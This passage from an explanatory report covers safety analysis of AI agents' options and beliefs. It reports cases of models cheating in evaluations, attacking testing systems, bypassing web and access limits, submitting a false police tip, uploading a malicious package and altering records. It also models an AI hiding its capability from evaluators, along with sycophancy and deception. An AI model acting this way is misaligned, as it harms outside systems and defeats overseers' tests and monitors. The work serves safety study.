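A careful engineer might rename the table. If the payroll program needs it, the program fails with an error message and somebody restores the old name. Suppose renaming is worth 9.5 if the table is unused, because of the delay, and −5 if the table is needed. Its expected utility is 14.5*p* − 5. When *p* is 0.95, this is about 8.8, compared with 8.5 for asking and 4.5 for deleting. An agent that considered renaming would choose it whenever *p* was between about 0.889 and 0.9948. An analyst who hadn't considered it would wrongly predict, throughout that range, that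 the agent would ask or immediately delete the table.

To predict a choice, the analyst needs the list of actions the system considers. Carlsmith points out that an AI's search can miss plans it would have rejected as well as plans it would have liked, but missing a plan it would have rejected doesn't change what it does. The list of what is possible is a better guide for designing safeguards, because the lists of what the system has the skill to do and what it considers can grow without any change to its permissions. A newer model may be able to rewrite the payroll program, for example. A message can also bring a new option to an agent's attention, as happened when Vaid's agents saw a teammate's cheat in the shared record.

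An extra option can do a system's owner a great deal of harm, even though the system is never worse off for having it by its own estimate, since the best option on a longer list is at least as good as the best on a shorter one. The overconfident agent described earlier deletes a table when asking would have been nine points better. If the owner takes away its permission to delete without approval, it asks. Carlsmith calls restricting an AI's options in this way "option control", and distinguishes it from "motivation control", which means shaping the AI's goals.

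### How finely should an analyst divide the options?

Suppose an analyst merges asking and stopping into a single option, "do not delete without permission". When *p* is 0.95, asking is worth 8.5 and stopping 0. If the analyst values the merged option at the average of the two, 4.25, it looks slightly worse than deleting, which is worth 4.5, so the analyst predicts a deletion when the system would actually ask. The merged option should have the value of whichever action the system prefers, 8.5. Even then, the prediction doesn't show whether the system will ask or stop.

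Dividing options too finely causes errors as well, particularly in models that allow for some randomness in choice. A common one makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its utility:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

If deleting and asking have the same utility, each has a probability of one half. If the analyst then splits asking into "ask by email" and "ask by chat", each with that same utility, the probability of deletion falls to a third, although the agent has not changed. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, after the example of painting half a city's buses a different colour, which should not make fewer people drive.

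Analysts can sensibly list two actions separately when their consequences differ in some state of the world that matters to the analysis. Email and chat can be listed as one action if the same person answers both. Deleting a table that has a backup needs a separate entry from deleting one that doesn't, because the data can be recovered only from the backup.

### The York method

Three engineers at the University of York developed a procedure for building such lists. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, call it Decision Safety Analysis and apply it to small robots that deliver packages inside a university building. It has five steps:

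1. The analysts identify the features of the environment that matter to the decision. They take these from a description of the conditions in which the system should operate. In one scenario, a robot may be approaching a blind corner with an object in its path.
2. They find the points at which the system must decide something and list the options at each. The options come from the variables that the system controls. A robot controls only its speed and direction, so it can continue at its current speed, continue more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait.
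3. They combine every option with the real state of the world and with what the system believes about it. The corner may or may not be there, and the robot may or may not believe that it is, which gives sixteen combinations with the four options.
4. They work out what would happen in each combination and mark the hazardous ones.
5. They look for causes of the hazardous combinations and write safety requirements or change the design to prevent them.

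Step 3 separates the real state from the robot's belief, so the analysis contains both an objective and a subjective model. If the robot does not know about a blind corner ahead, continuing at full speed is hazardous. Taking another route is safe, but Osborne and colleagues note that the robot has then made a safe choice based on a mistaken understanding. If the robot wrongly believes there is a corner, stopping suddenly may itself be unsafe.

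The remedy depends on what blocks the robot's view. For permanent corners, Osborne and colleagues require the building's management system to slow the robots down. That would not help when somebody leaves a bag against a desk, so the robot must also detect for itself when it cannot see as far as usual.

In the same example, the single action "continue more slowly" covers everything from a crawl to a barely noticeable change in speed, so the analysis can conclude only that it is hazardous but perhaps less severe. One of the resulting requirements therefore sets a speed of 0.25 metres per second near blind corners. Likewise, Osborne and colleagues point out that an autonomous shuttle stopping to wait at an empty roundabout could cause a rear-end collision if it brakes suddenly, even though stopping might seem safe.

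The analysis produced 32 safety requirements. For comparison, the team also ran a conventional hazard study, which applies a standard set of prompts to every logical step in the robots' task diagrams. It generated 834 lines of analysis and no further requirements for the robots. This is good evidence that the York method saves effort, but weaker evidence that it finds everything, because both analyses used the same diagrams and could have missed whatever the diagrams left out. Osborne and colleagues warn that the analysis can miss critical interactions if the description of the environment lacks a key element. They had tried the method on only one robot system, in a building they could control, and had not yet extended it to sequences of decisions.

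### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The American engineer Nancy Leveson started instead with the states a system should never be in. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The method has four steps, and the database agent can illustrate each.

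Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. The company wants to avoid losing data it needs, and the hazard is that a needed table has no recoverable copy. Deleting a table is not a hazard in itself, because the company can restore a wrongly deleted table from a good backup. A second hazard is that the company still holds customer records it is legally required to erase.

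Analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they receive. The owner gives the agent instructions and permissions, and the agent reports to the owner. The agent sends commands to the database, which returns logs and error messages. Dobbe argues for including people and institutions as well as the AI model, citing a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot. US investigators found that Autopilot could not identify the truck crossing the car's path, and that its design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. An analysis of the car's decisions alone would have missed the second problem.

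The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. For every command, the analysts ask about four kinds of error, and for the deletion command they might write:

| Kind of error | Example for the database agent |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The agent keeps customer records after the legal deadline for erasing them |
| It gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | The agent deletes a table that the payroll program reads and that has no backup |
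| It gives the command at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a table before the backup has finished |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The agent goes on deleting a batch of tables after the owner has withdrawn the request |

The analysts repeat this for the agent's questions and for the owner's approvals. For example, an agent may ask about a table only after deleting it, or an owner may approve a request without reading it.

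Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the controller's model of the process does not match the process. In a decision model, this is a mismatch between the subjective and the objective model. The database agent might delete a needed table because somebody switched off logging, as in the earlier example. They could then require the agent to check that logging was on all month. They could also have the database refuse any deletion until a backup exists on a separate system.

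Dobbe lists four things a controller needs: a goal, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe it, and a model of it. These correspond closely to the aims, options, information links and beliefs of a decision model.

The backup rule protects the table from any command that goes through the database, whatever the agent's reason for deleting it. STPA therefore depends less than the York method on foreseeing each choice, but it still depends on the control structure being right. In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted the storage volume on which the database ran, so a rule enforced by the database would not have stopped it.

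### When the list is too short

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that its own work had overlooked an action open to a model. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one test that was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

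An analyst who listed only ways of attacking the practice network, plus giving up, would have left this action out of the model. The decision model still helps explain why an agent might choose such an action when its task is impossible. In the earlier formula for cheating, *h* is the agent's estimate of the chance that honest work will succeed, and it should fall towards zero as honest attempts keep failing. Even a workaround that is unlikely to succeed can then look best to an agent that gives the rule little weight.

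Every model in AISI's analysis sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. They looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the exercise or tried to get the answer out of the testing software. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a lot. The true rates of cheating may be higher than those reported, because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some attempts.

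The results also make it harder to find out which options a system considers. The reasoning that the models wrote while they worked often did not mention the cheating. Opus 4.7, which chooses how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. An analyst who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model never considered cheating. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

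Similar problems have occurred on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

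An analyst who merges several actions into one option can miss important differences between them, as the best-known case shows. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic almost twelve weeks later. "Submit a form" was presumably an expected action in such a test, but it covers both sending a test query to a shop and sending a false tip to the police, which have very different consequences. Nobody could have listed every form in advance because the pages were random.

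Fortune also reports a case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. This option was foreseeable because submitting the forms was the next step after the intended stopping point. An analyst who left it off the list because it was against the rules would be confusing the actions the system is permitted to take with those it is able to take.

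An analyst can also be wrong about the environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. Some models, including Mythos 5, then gained unauthorised access to real systems. A list of actions based on the intended test would therefore have been wrong.

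### Can an analyst show that a list is complete?

Analysts can list every action open to a system in a closed setting. A chess program, for example, can make only the moves that the rules allow. The York robots come close to this, because every movement is some combination of speed and direction. In both cases, the list is complete because somebody has fixed the interface between the system and the world.

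The same approach is useless for an agent that types commands, because its options are all the texts it could type. If it builds commands from a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands that are twenty pieces long. Nobody could list them all, and the list would not show which commands delete a payroll table. There is also no general shortcut for agents that can write and run programs, because the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Operators can avoid this problem by running only simple programs that they know how to check, but this makes the agent less useful.

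Adding a line for "anything else" makes the list complete in a purely logical sense. The difficulty is that nobody knows what value or probability to give it. Analysts can get a rough probability from test runs, using a method that the British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised. They sort the runs by the kind of action the agent took and count how many kinds appeared exactly once. Dividing that number by the number of runs gives an estimate of the chance that the next run will bring something new:

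$$P(\text{new kind})\approx\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

If five kinds of action each appeared only once in 1,000 runs of the database agent, the estimated chance of a new kind of action in the next run is 0.5 per cent. This estimate does not measure how harmful the new action would be, and it applies only if the next run resembles the earlier ones. The AISI model took its most surprising action in a test that was broken by accident, so a thousand runs of working tests might have given little warning of it.

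Developers also rely on measures that do not require a complete list of actions. The simplest is to remove many options at once. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. As long as the disconnection works, this rules out actions on real websites, including actions nobody had thought of, but it also makes the tests less like real use.

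Another approach is to catch unexpected actions as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the records of recent tests and found several configuration mistakes that models had used, none of which had compromised outside systems. AISI staff also read through test records by hand before publishing results. A classifier can recognise an action that nobody listed, but only if it resembles what the designers had in mind. AISI warns that such methods may become less effective as models improve.

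Developers can also add actions to the list after seeing an agent take them. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person standing in for the user. It presents these cases as starting points for measuring similar failures and building safeguards. For the database agent, the PocketOS incident would add "delete the storage volume" to the list. The analyst should then identify what else the database depends on or is connected to, such as its backups, its access keys and the account that pays for the server, and check whether the agent can reach any of them.

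## How are a system's beliefs about its environment represented?

After listing a system's options, an analyst needs to describe what the system believes each one will do. The usual shortcut is to use a single model of the environment as both the truth and the system's belief. The corridor POMDP described earlier works this way. The agent does not know which square it is in, but it knows exactly how often its moves fail and what each square looks like, so it cannot be mistaken about how the corridor works.

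With several parties, the shortcut becomes the common-knowledge assumption: everyone knows the model, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### What a single model hides

The database agent with the misleading query log has a belief of 0.995 when the true probability is 0.9. An analyst needs the first figure to predict the agent's choice and the second to value that choice. Using 0.9 for both wrongly predicts that the agent will ask first. Using 0.995 for both correctly predicts a deletion but values it at 9.45 instead of −1. No other single figure gives both the right choice and the right value, because the agent deletes without asking only if its belief is above 0.99, and at any such figure the deletion appears to be worth at least 8.9.

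The people who design a test can also be mistaken about it. According to Axios, a misunderstanding had left some cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. An analyst who assumed that this belief was true would have considered the upload harmless.

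Such statements do not settle what a system believed. After an agent took real-world actions during one of AISI's own tests, AISI described the evidence as mixed and could not yet say how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. Keeping two accounts lets the analyst leave that question open while still stating clearly what the agent did to real systems.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot correct

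Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model an agent that learns from feedback and separate how its environment works from what it believes about that environment. The objective process *Q* gives the true probability of each consequence of each action. The agent never sees *Q*, but has a class of subjective models, *Q*<sub>θ</sub>, where each value of θ stands for one way the world might work. The agent settles on the model that best fits what it has observed, then takes the action that is best according to that model.

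The class is misspecified if, for some action *a*, even the best-fitting model is wrong:

$$\min_{\theta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)>0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how much a model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and is zero only when they are identical. More evidence will not lead a misspecified agent to the true probabilities, because the agent can only choose among its own models, and none of them is correct.

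Xu and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, the agent assumes that users approve of flattery with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ. Suppose users actually approve of 90 per cent of honest answers and 70 per cent of flattering ones. An agent that begins by flattering sees 70 per cent approval, infers that honesty would get 30 per cent, and keeps flattering. One that begins honestly sees 90 per cent approval, infers that flattery would get 10 per cent, and stays honest. If users instead approve of 40 per cent of honest answers and 20 per cent of flattering ones, the agent never settles, because whichever kind of answer it gives, it sees less than 50 per cent approval and infers that the other kind would get more.

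An agent that could represent the approval rates for honest and flattering answers separately would learn to be honest whenever honesty earned more approval. For the misspecified agent, Xu and colleagues proved that honesty is the only lasting outcome if and only if users approve of more than half of honest answers and less than half of flattering ones. They report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the predicted patterns. But the proof depends on what the agent can represent, which an analyst would have to establish separately for any real system.

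In another of their models, an agent chooses whether to deceive someone, and its estimate of the chance of being caught must stay within a fixed range. If the range is 1 to 5 per cent and the true chance is 40 per cent, the agent's estimate rises to 5 per cent and stays there, however often it is caught. If deception looks worthwhile at 5 per cent, the agent will keep deceiving. An agent that never deceives gets no evidence about the risk, so any belief in the range fits its experience.

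### The evaluation game

The users in these models are just a source of feedback. When the other party is also working out what the system will do, the system's beliefs about that party's beliefs matter too. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend influence diagrams to cover such cases. (A MAID is a multi-agent influence diagram, in which each decision and utility node belongs to a particular party.)

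The main example is a test of an AI system whose capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI knows its capability and reports it, truthfully or not. A human then decides whether to deploy the AI. The human is testing for honesty, but the AI believes the test is for dangerous capabilities.

| | The human's model, which is correct | The AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The true capability and the report | The report only |
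| Human's payoff for deploying | +1 if the AI was honest, −5 if not | +1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| AI's payoff | +1 if deployed, −1 if not | +1 if deployed, −1 if not |

In the human's model, the human's best policy is to deploy the AI only if its report is true, and the AI's best response is to tell the truth. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither party could do better by changing only its own policy.

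The AI's model has a different equilibrium, in which the AI always reports low capability and the human deploys it only after such a report. The human in this model cannot tell a weak AI from a capable one that is hiding its ability. Deploying is still worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 on average, compared with 0 for refusing.

The AI acts on its model and the human acts on the correct one. If the AI's capability is low, its report is true and the human deploys it. If its capability is high, it hides this, and the human sees that the report is false and does not deploy it. The AI expects a payoff of 1 every time but gets 0.8 on average.

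This outcome is not an equilibrium in either model. In the human's model, the AI would do better by telling the truth. In the AI's model, the human cannot detect the lie and would lose by refusing to deploy after a low report. An analyst who assumed that both parties shared one of the models would therefore wrongly expect the human to deploy a highly capable AI, either because it was honest or because it had successfully hidden its capability.

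### Beliefs about beliefs

The framework that Foxabbott and colleagues propose has three parts: a set of agents *N*, a set of subjective models, and one member of that set, *S*\*, which is the objective model. Each subjective model *S* consists of an influence diagram and a belief for every agent:

$$S=\big(\mathcal{M}^S,\,(P_i^S)_{i\in N}\big)$$

The diagram *M*<sup>S</sup> shows what causes what, who observes what and what each agent wants. *P*<sub>i</sub><sup>S</sup> is the probability that agent *i* assigns to each model in the set if *S* is the true one. Every model in the set also specifies the agents' beliefs, so the analyst can follow these from one model to the next to work out beliefs about beliefs to any depth.

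The evaluation game needs only two models. In the first, *S*<sup>H</sup>, the diagram is correct, the human is certain of *S*<sup>H</sup>, and the AI is certain of *S*<sup>A</sup>. In the second, *S*<sup>A</sup>, the diagram is the AI's mistaken one and both parties are certain of *S*<sup>A</sup>. The AI is therefore wrong about the test and wrong to think the human shares its view, and the human knows this. To find what the human thinks the AI thinks the human believes, the analyst starts at *S*<sup>H</sup>, where the AI believes *S*<sup>A</sup>, then looks up the human's belief in *S*<sup>A</sup>, which is again *S*<sup>A</sup>.

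The beliefs must meet one condition, which Foxabbott and colleagues call coherence:

$$P_i^S\big(\{S' : P_i^{S'}=P_i^S\}\big)=1$$

Under this condition, an agent assigns zero probability to any model in which its own beliefs differ from its actual ones. It can be wrong about the test and about the human's beliefs, but not about its own beliefs. The condition applies to the beliefs that the analyst attributes to the system, so a language model that describes its own reasoning poorly does not necessarily violate it.

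An agent can be uncertain about which model is correct. Suppose a highly capable AI assigns probability 0.6 to the capability test and 0.4 to the honesty test, and expects the human to act in each as described above. Hiding its capability gets it deployed in the first test and rejected in the second, for an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Honesty reverses these outcomes, for an expected payoff of −0.2. The AI therefore hides its capability whenever it thinks the capability test is more likely.

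Ordinary influence diagrams are the special case in which every agent gives the objective model a probability of 1. Economists usually relax this only partly. Following John Harsanyi, they assume that all parties start from the same prior probabilities and disagree only because they have received different information. The evaluation game does not fit that assumption, because the AI gives *S*<sup>H</sup> a probability of zero whichever model is true. A shared prior would also have to give it zero, and the human could not then believe the truth. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore drop the shared prior.

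They also note that the "objective" model can be read as the modeller's beliefs. This reading is safer because the modeller may also be wrong about the environment.

### Why Nash equilibrium predicts too little

Foxabbott and colleagues proved that these games have a Nash equilibrium if everything in them is finite and no party forgets what it has seen or done. But they argue that Nash equilibrium is an unrealistic guide to behaviour when beliefs conflict.

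A policy must also cover situations the agent considers impossible. The real human is certain that the test is for honesty, so nothing the human's policy prescribes for a capability test affects the human's expected payoff. Any behaviour there is a best response, even tossing a coin. But the AI is certain that it is in a capability test, so it takes only that part of the human's policy into account.

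In Foxabbott and colleagues' example, the AI always reports low capability and expects the human to act at random. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the AI has no reason to expect random behaviour from a human who, as the AI sees it, would gain by deploying. Because Nash equilibrium allows such unfounded expectations, it also allows a stranger equilibrium, in which the human's policy for a capability test is to deploy every AI. Telling the truth is then also a best response for the AI, so a highly capable AI would report its capability and expect the human to deploy it anyway, at a loss of 5. An analyst could therefore justify opposite predictions about what a highly capable AI will report.

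What is missing is common knowledge of rationality: each party should expect the others to act sensibly given what it thinks they believe.

### Finite levels of belief

Real agents probably do not reason about each other's beliefs without end, so the replacement stops at a lowest level, where an agent takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed. That agent faces an ordinary decision problem and maximises expected utility. The analyst solves this problem, uses the solution as a fixed policy in the level above, and repeats until every party has a policy.

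For the evaluation game, Foxabbott and colleagues suppose that the AI thinks the human expects a truthful report. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The analyst works out what the human would do in the AI's imagination. This human trusts the report and wants to avoid deploying a highly capable AI, so deploys only after a report of low capability.
2. The AI expects this, so it always reports low capability and expects to be deployed.
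3. The real human foresees the AI's report, sees its true capability, and deploys it only if the report is true.

The result is the outcome described earlier, in which a highly capable AI hides its ability and is rejected. Unlike Nash equilibrium, the method rules out an AI that expects the human to act at random. It also requires each agent to give some probability to a model containing every situation it might face, since otherwise it would have no basis for choosing in the situations left out.

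Whether the AI hides its capability can depend on how many steps of reasoning the analyst models. Suppose the AI assumes that the human reasons one step further and so expects every AI to report low capability. If one AI in ten is highly capable, this imagined human still deploys after a low report, because the average value of deploying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If one in five is highly capable, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, so the human refuses and the AI has nothing to gain by hiding its capability. An analyst who isn't sure how many steps a system takes should try several.

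### Two cars and a left turn

Before building a system, engineers often want to know whether any system with certain sensors and certain ways of representing the world could do the job. The computer scientist Astrid Rakow developed a method for answering this question, which *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) illustrates with two cars approaching each other in opposite lanes ("doxastic" means relating to belief).

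Ego, an autonomous car, must above all avoid a collision. Its second goal is to turn left across another car's path. The road is a row of squares. The other car is either slow, moving one square at a time, or fast, covering two squares on its first move. Ego first drives one square forward to the junction. If the other car is fast, it gets out of the way in time and Ego can turn. If it is slow, turning causes a collision, so Ego should drive straight on.

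Ego can sense only the other car's colour, not its speed or distance. Its engineers have programmed it to assume that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow.

A belief in this framework is a set of possible worlds with no probabilities attached. Each possible world is a small model with a past, a present and possible futures. The engineers decide which beliefs Ego can hold. They may also build in statements that Ego treats as known, such as "a turn is only possible at the second square". A separate model represents the actual world, and Ego's possible worlds may be completely different from it.

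Ego's faulty colour sensor swaps red and blue when the other car is far away, so at first Ego mistakes a fast car for a slow one and vice versa. This does no harm, because its first move is the same in either case. By the time it has to choose, the cars are close together and it sees the right colour.

If the sensor always swaps the colours and Ego trusts it, Ego turns in front of slow cars and gives up the turn when the other car is fast. Rakow (2023) points out in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that a rational system makes the worst possible decisions here. An engineer could fix this with a rule that reverses Ego's choices. Ego would then drive safely, but its actions would make no sense given its beliefs, and Rakow warns that such rules may not cover unforeseen situations.

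In another of her examples, Ego is always wrong about the other car's colour, but it is also wrong about what to do when it meets a car of that colour. The two errors cancel out, so Ego performs as well as if it knew the truth. A system can therefore perform well without being grounded, meaning without having true beliefs about the effects of its actions.

Rakow proved that an algorithm can always answer the engineers' question. The engineers supply the model of the truth, a ranked list of goals, the built-in knowledge, what Ego can observe and the beliefs it can hold. The algorithm first works out which actions each belief would justify. An action is justified if it belongs to a best plan and Ego can take it without knowing which of its possible worlds is real. The algorithm then treats forming beliefs as a game against the environment and constructs a way of turning observations into beliefs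 that always leads Ego to act well, if one exists.

If no choice is justified by what the system believes, the engineers have to change something. A car that needs fuel but doesn't know whether the filling station is to the left or the right can't justify turning either way, so it needs another sensor, more built-in knowledge or a less demanding goal. One of these can sometimes replace another. In one of Rakow's examples, a car calculates its average acceleration from its speed and a clock. Its position sensor could replace the speed sensor but fails in the rain, so the car can rely on it only if it knows that it will not rain.

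The main limitation is scale. The time needed for the central step can grow doubly exponentially, and Rakow intends the method for simple, abstract models early in the design process.

### The worst case and the likely case

Rakow treats the environment as an adversary, so a plan counts as successful only if it works whatever the other car does. A probabilistic model lets Ego accept a small risk. Suppose turning is worth 10 if the other car is fast and −1,000 if it is slow, and driving on is worth 0. Ego then turns if it thinks the probability that the other car is fast is above 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. In the adversarial model, Ego never turns as long as it thinks the other car might be slow.

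Now suppose that fast and slow cars are equally common and that the colour sensor is occasionally wrong. With an error rate of 5 per cent, a car seen as red has a 0.95 probability of being fast, so the probabilistic Ego drives on. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the probability is 0.995 and it turns. The adversarial Ego does not distinguish between these rates. If its possible worlds include a faulty sensor, no sighting can rule out a slow car, so it never turns. Otherwise, it treats every reading as correct.

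The adversarial approach uses no probabilities, so misjudged probabilities cannot affect it, but it makes the list of possible worlds even more important. It also does not need to represent beliefs about other agents' beliefs, because a plan that works whatever the other driver does will work regardless of what that driver thinks. Rakow leaves such beliefs out for a similar reason, since designers of safety-critical systems usually rely on cautious approximations. However, she expects them to be essential for features such as comfort and entertainment.

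A worst-case analysis would not predict which report the AI chooses in the evaluation game, because no report guarantees deployment if the human might do anything at all. The AI's choice depends on what it thinks the human wants and can see.

### What an analyst must write down

To specify a belief for the database agent, an analyst would need to answer these questions:

- Which accounts of the environment can the agent represent? For example, do any of them allow for somebody having switched logging off?
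- Does the agent give those accounts probabilities or only treat them as possible, and where does it start?
- What does it observe, and how far does it trust each source?
- What does it think the owner knows, wants and will do, and at what level does this reasoning stop?
- How does the environment really work, as far as the analyst can tell?

In Rakow's framework, the engineers choose the answer to the first question. But an AI agent learns its world-model in training, as Levine points out, so an analyst has to infer it. An error in this answer is often the most serious, because evidence cannot correct it. Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero. An agent that gives no probability to logging being off will therefore misread every empty log, just as Xu and colleagues' flatterer misreads every approval.

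Beliefs about what other parties see and want can matter just as much, and they can matter in combination. The AI in the evaluation game makes two mistakes about the human, and an analyst can correct them one at a time. The table gives the payoff that a highly capable AI would expect from each report, if it thinks the human expects it to be truthful:

| What the AI believes about the human | Reports high capability | Reports low capability |
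|---|---|---|
| Sees the true capability and wants honesty (correct) | +1 | −1 |
| Sees only the report and wants honesty | +1 | +1 |
| Sees the true capability and wants it to be low | −1 | −1 |
| Sees only the report and wants low capability (the AI's belief) | −1 | +1 |

The AI gains by lying only if it mistakenly believes both that the human cannot check its capability and that the human wants that capability to be low. If it makes only the first mistake and knows that the human wants honesty, it expects to be deployed whatever it reports. If it makes only the second and knows that the human can see its capability, it expects to be rejected whatever it reports. Correcting either mistake removes the AI's reason to lie, but it has a reason to tell the truth only once it has corrected both.

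## How much do a system's actions reveal about its beliefs?

An analyst usually has to infer an AI agent's beliefs from what it does. If the analyst knows the agent's aims and can watch it under many different conditions, its choices can reveal its beliefs in detail. If the analyst is also unsure of the aims, no amount of behaviour is enough to determine the beliefs without further assumptions.

### Finding the point where a choice changes

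Suppose the analyst wants to know how sure the database agent is that a table is unused. One choice reveals little. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that deletes without asking must have a belief above 0.99, but that could mean 0.991 or 0.99999. The analyst can learn more by changing the stakes. If a wrong deletion loses *L* points instead of 100, deleting beats asking when

$$L(1-p)<1$$

The analyst tells the agent about larger and larger losses until it starts to ask. An agent that starts to ask at a loss of 200 assigns a probability of 1/200 to somebody needing the table, and so 0.995 to the table being unused.

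Levine explains this switch-point method with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable decides which one works. Here the analyst changes probabilities instead of payoffs. To put numbers on it, suppose treatment A cures bacterial infections, treatment B cures viral ones, and a cure is worth 1. The analyst wants to know *b*, the agent's probability that a patient with a fever has a bacterial infection. In a simulation, the analyst leaves the patient's infection to chance with probability *q* and otherwise makes it viral. The agent knows *q*. By its own estimate, A works with probability *qb* and B with probability 1 − *qb*, so it is indifferent when *qb* is one half:

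$$b=\frac{1}{2q^*}$$

If the agent switches from B to A as *q* rises past 0.625, then *b* is 0.8. (If *b* is below one half, the agent never switches, and the analyst has to mix in bacterial infections instead.)

The same method can reveal the agent's beliefs about cause and effect. The analyst could force the patient's temperature up in one simulation and down in another. An agent that regards fever as a symptom will switch at the same *q* both times, because changing the temperature does not change the infection. An agent that thinks fever causes bacterial infections will switch at different points.

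### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) generalised this method into a theorem. If an agent chooses optimally however researchers change its environment, its switch points must be correct, and so must the probabilities calculated from them. Richens and Everitt proved that these switch points determine which variables directly or indirectly affect the agent's utility, how those variables affect one another, and with what probabilities. Such an agent must therefore have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its design.

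Real agents are rarely optimal. An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best attainable. If its regret is always small, the causal model recovered from its actions is approximately right, though it may leave out weak causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose with low regret.

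The theorem has several assumptions:

- The analyst knows the agent's utility function and which variables make up the environment.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its utility. A diagnosis, for example, does not change the disease. Ceriscioli and Mohan later extended the result to decisions that do have such effects, in *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (2025).
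- No single decision is best in every environment. If one were, the agent could always choose it and would not need to know anything.
- The agent does well under every local change to the environment and every random mixture of such changes. A local change might fix a variable, shift its value or hide one of the agent's observations. The agent knows which change is in force.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions. For example, a variable might affect how much an outcome varies but not its average. The agent's best choice would then never depend on it.

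Doing well under every change is a demanding requirement, but Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the model. Their proof also assumes that the analyst can consult the agent's exact policy as often as necessary, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Levine lists the number of sampled answers an analyst would need as an open problem.

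### Agents that pursue chains of goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that follow instructions. The analyst gives the agent a goal, which may be a chain of sub-goals to achieve in order or a choice between two such chains. The analyst again knows the agent's aim, because the agent tries to achieve whatever goal it receives.

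Suppose a command sometimes fails, and the analyst wants to know how often. The agent must run it 100 times and can meet its goal in either of two ways: the command succeeds at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. The agent must choose one at the start, so it is effectively placing a bet. If it bets on "more than *r*" for every *r* below 70 and on "at most *r*" from 70 upwards, the command probably succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

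The theorem covers every probability that an action leads from one state to another. Let *P* be the true probability and *P̂* the analyst's estimate. Suppose that, for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

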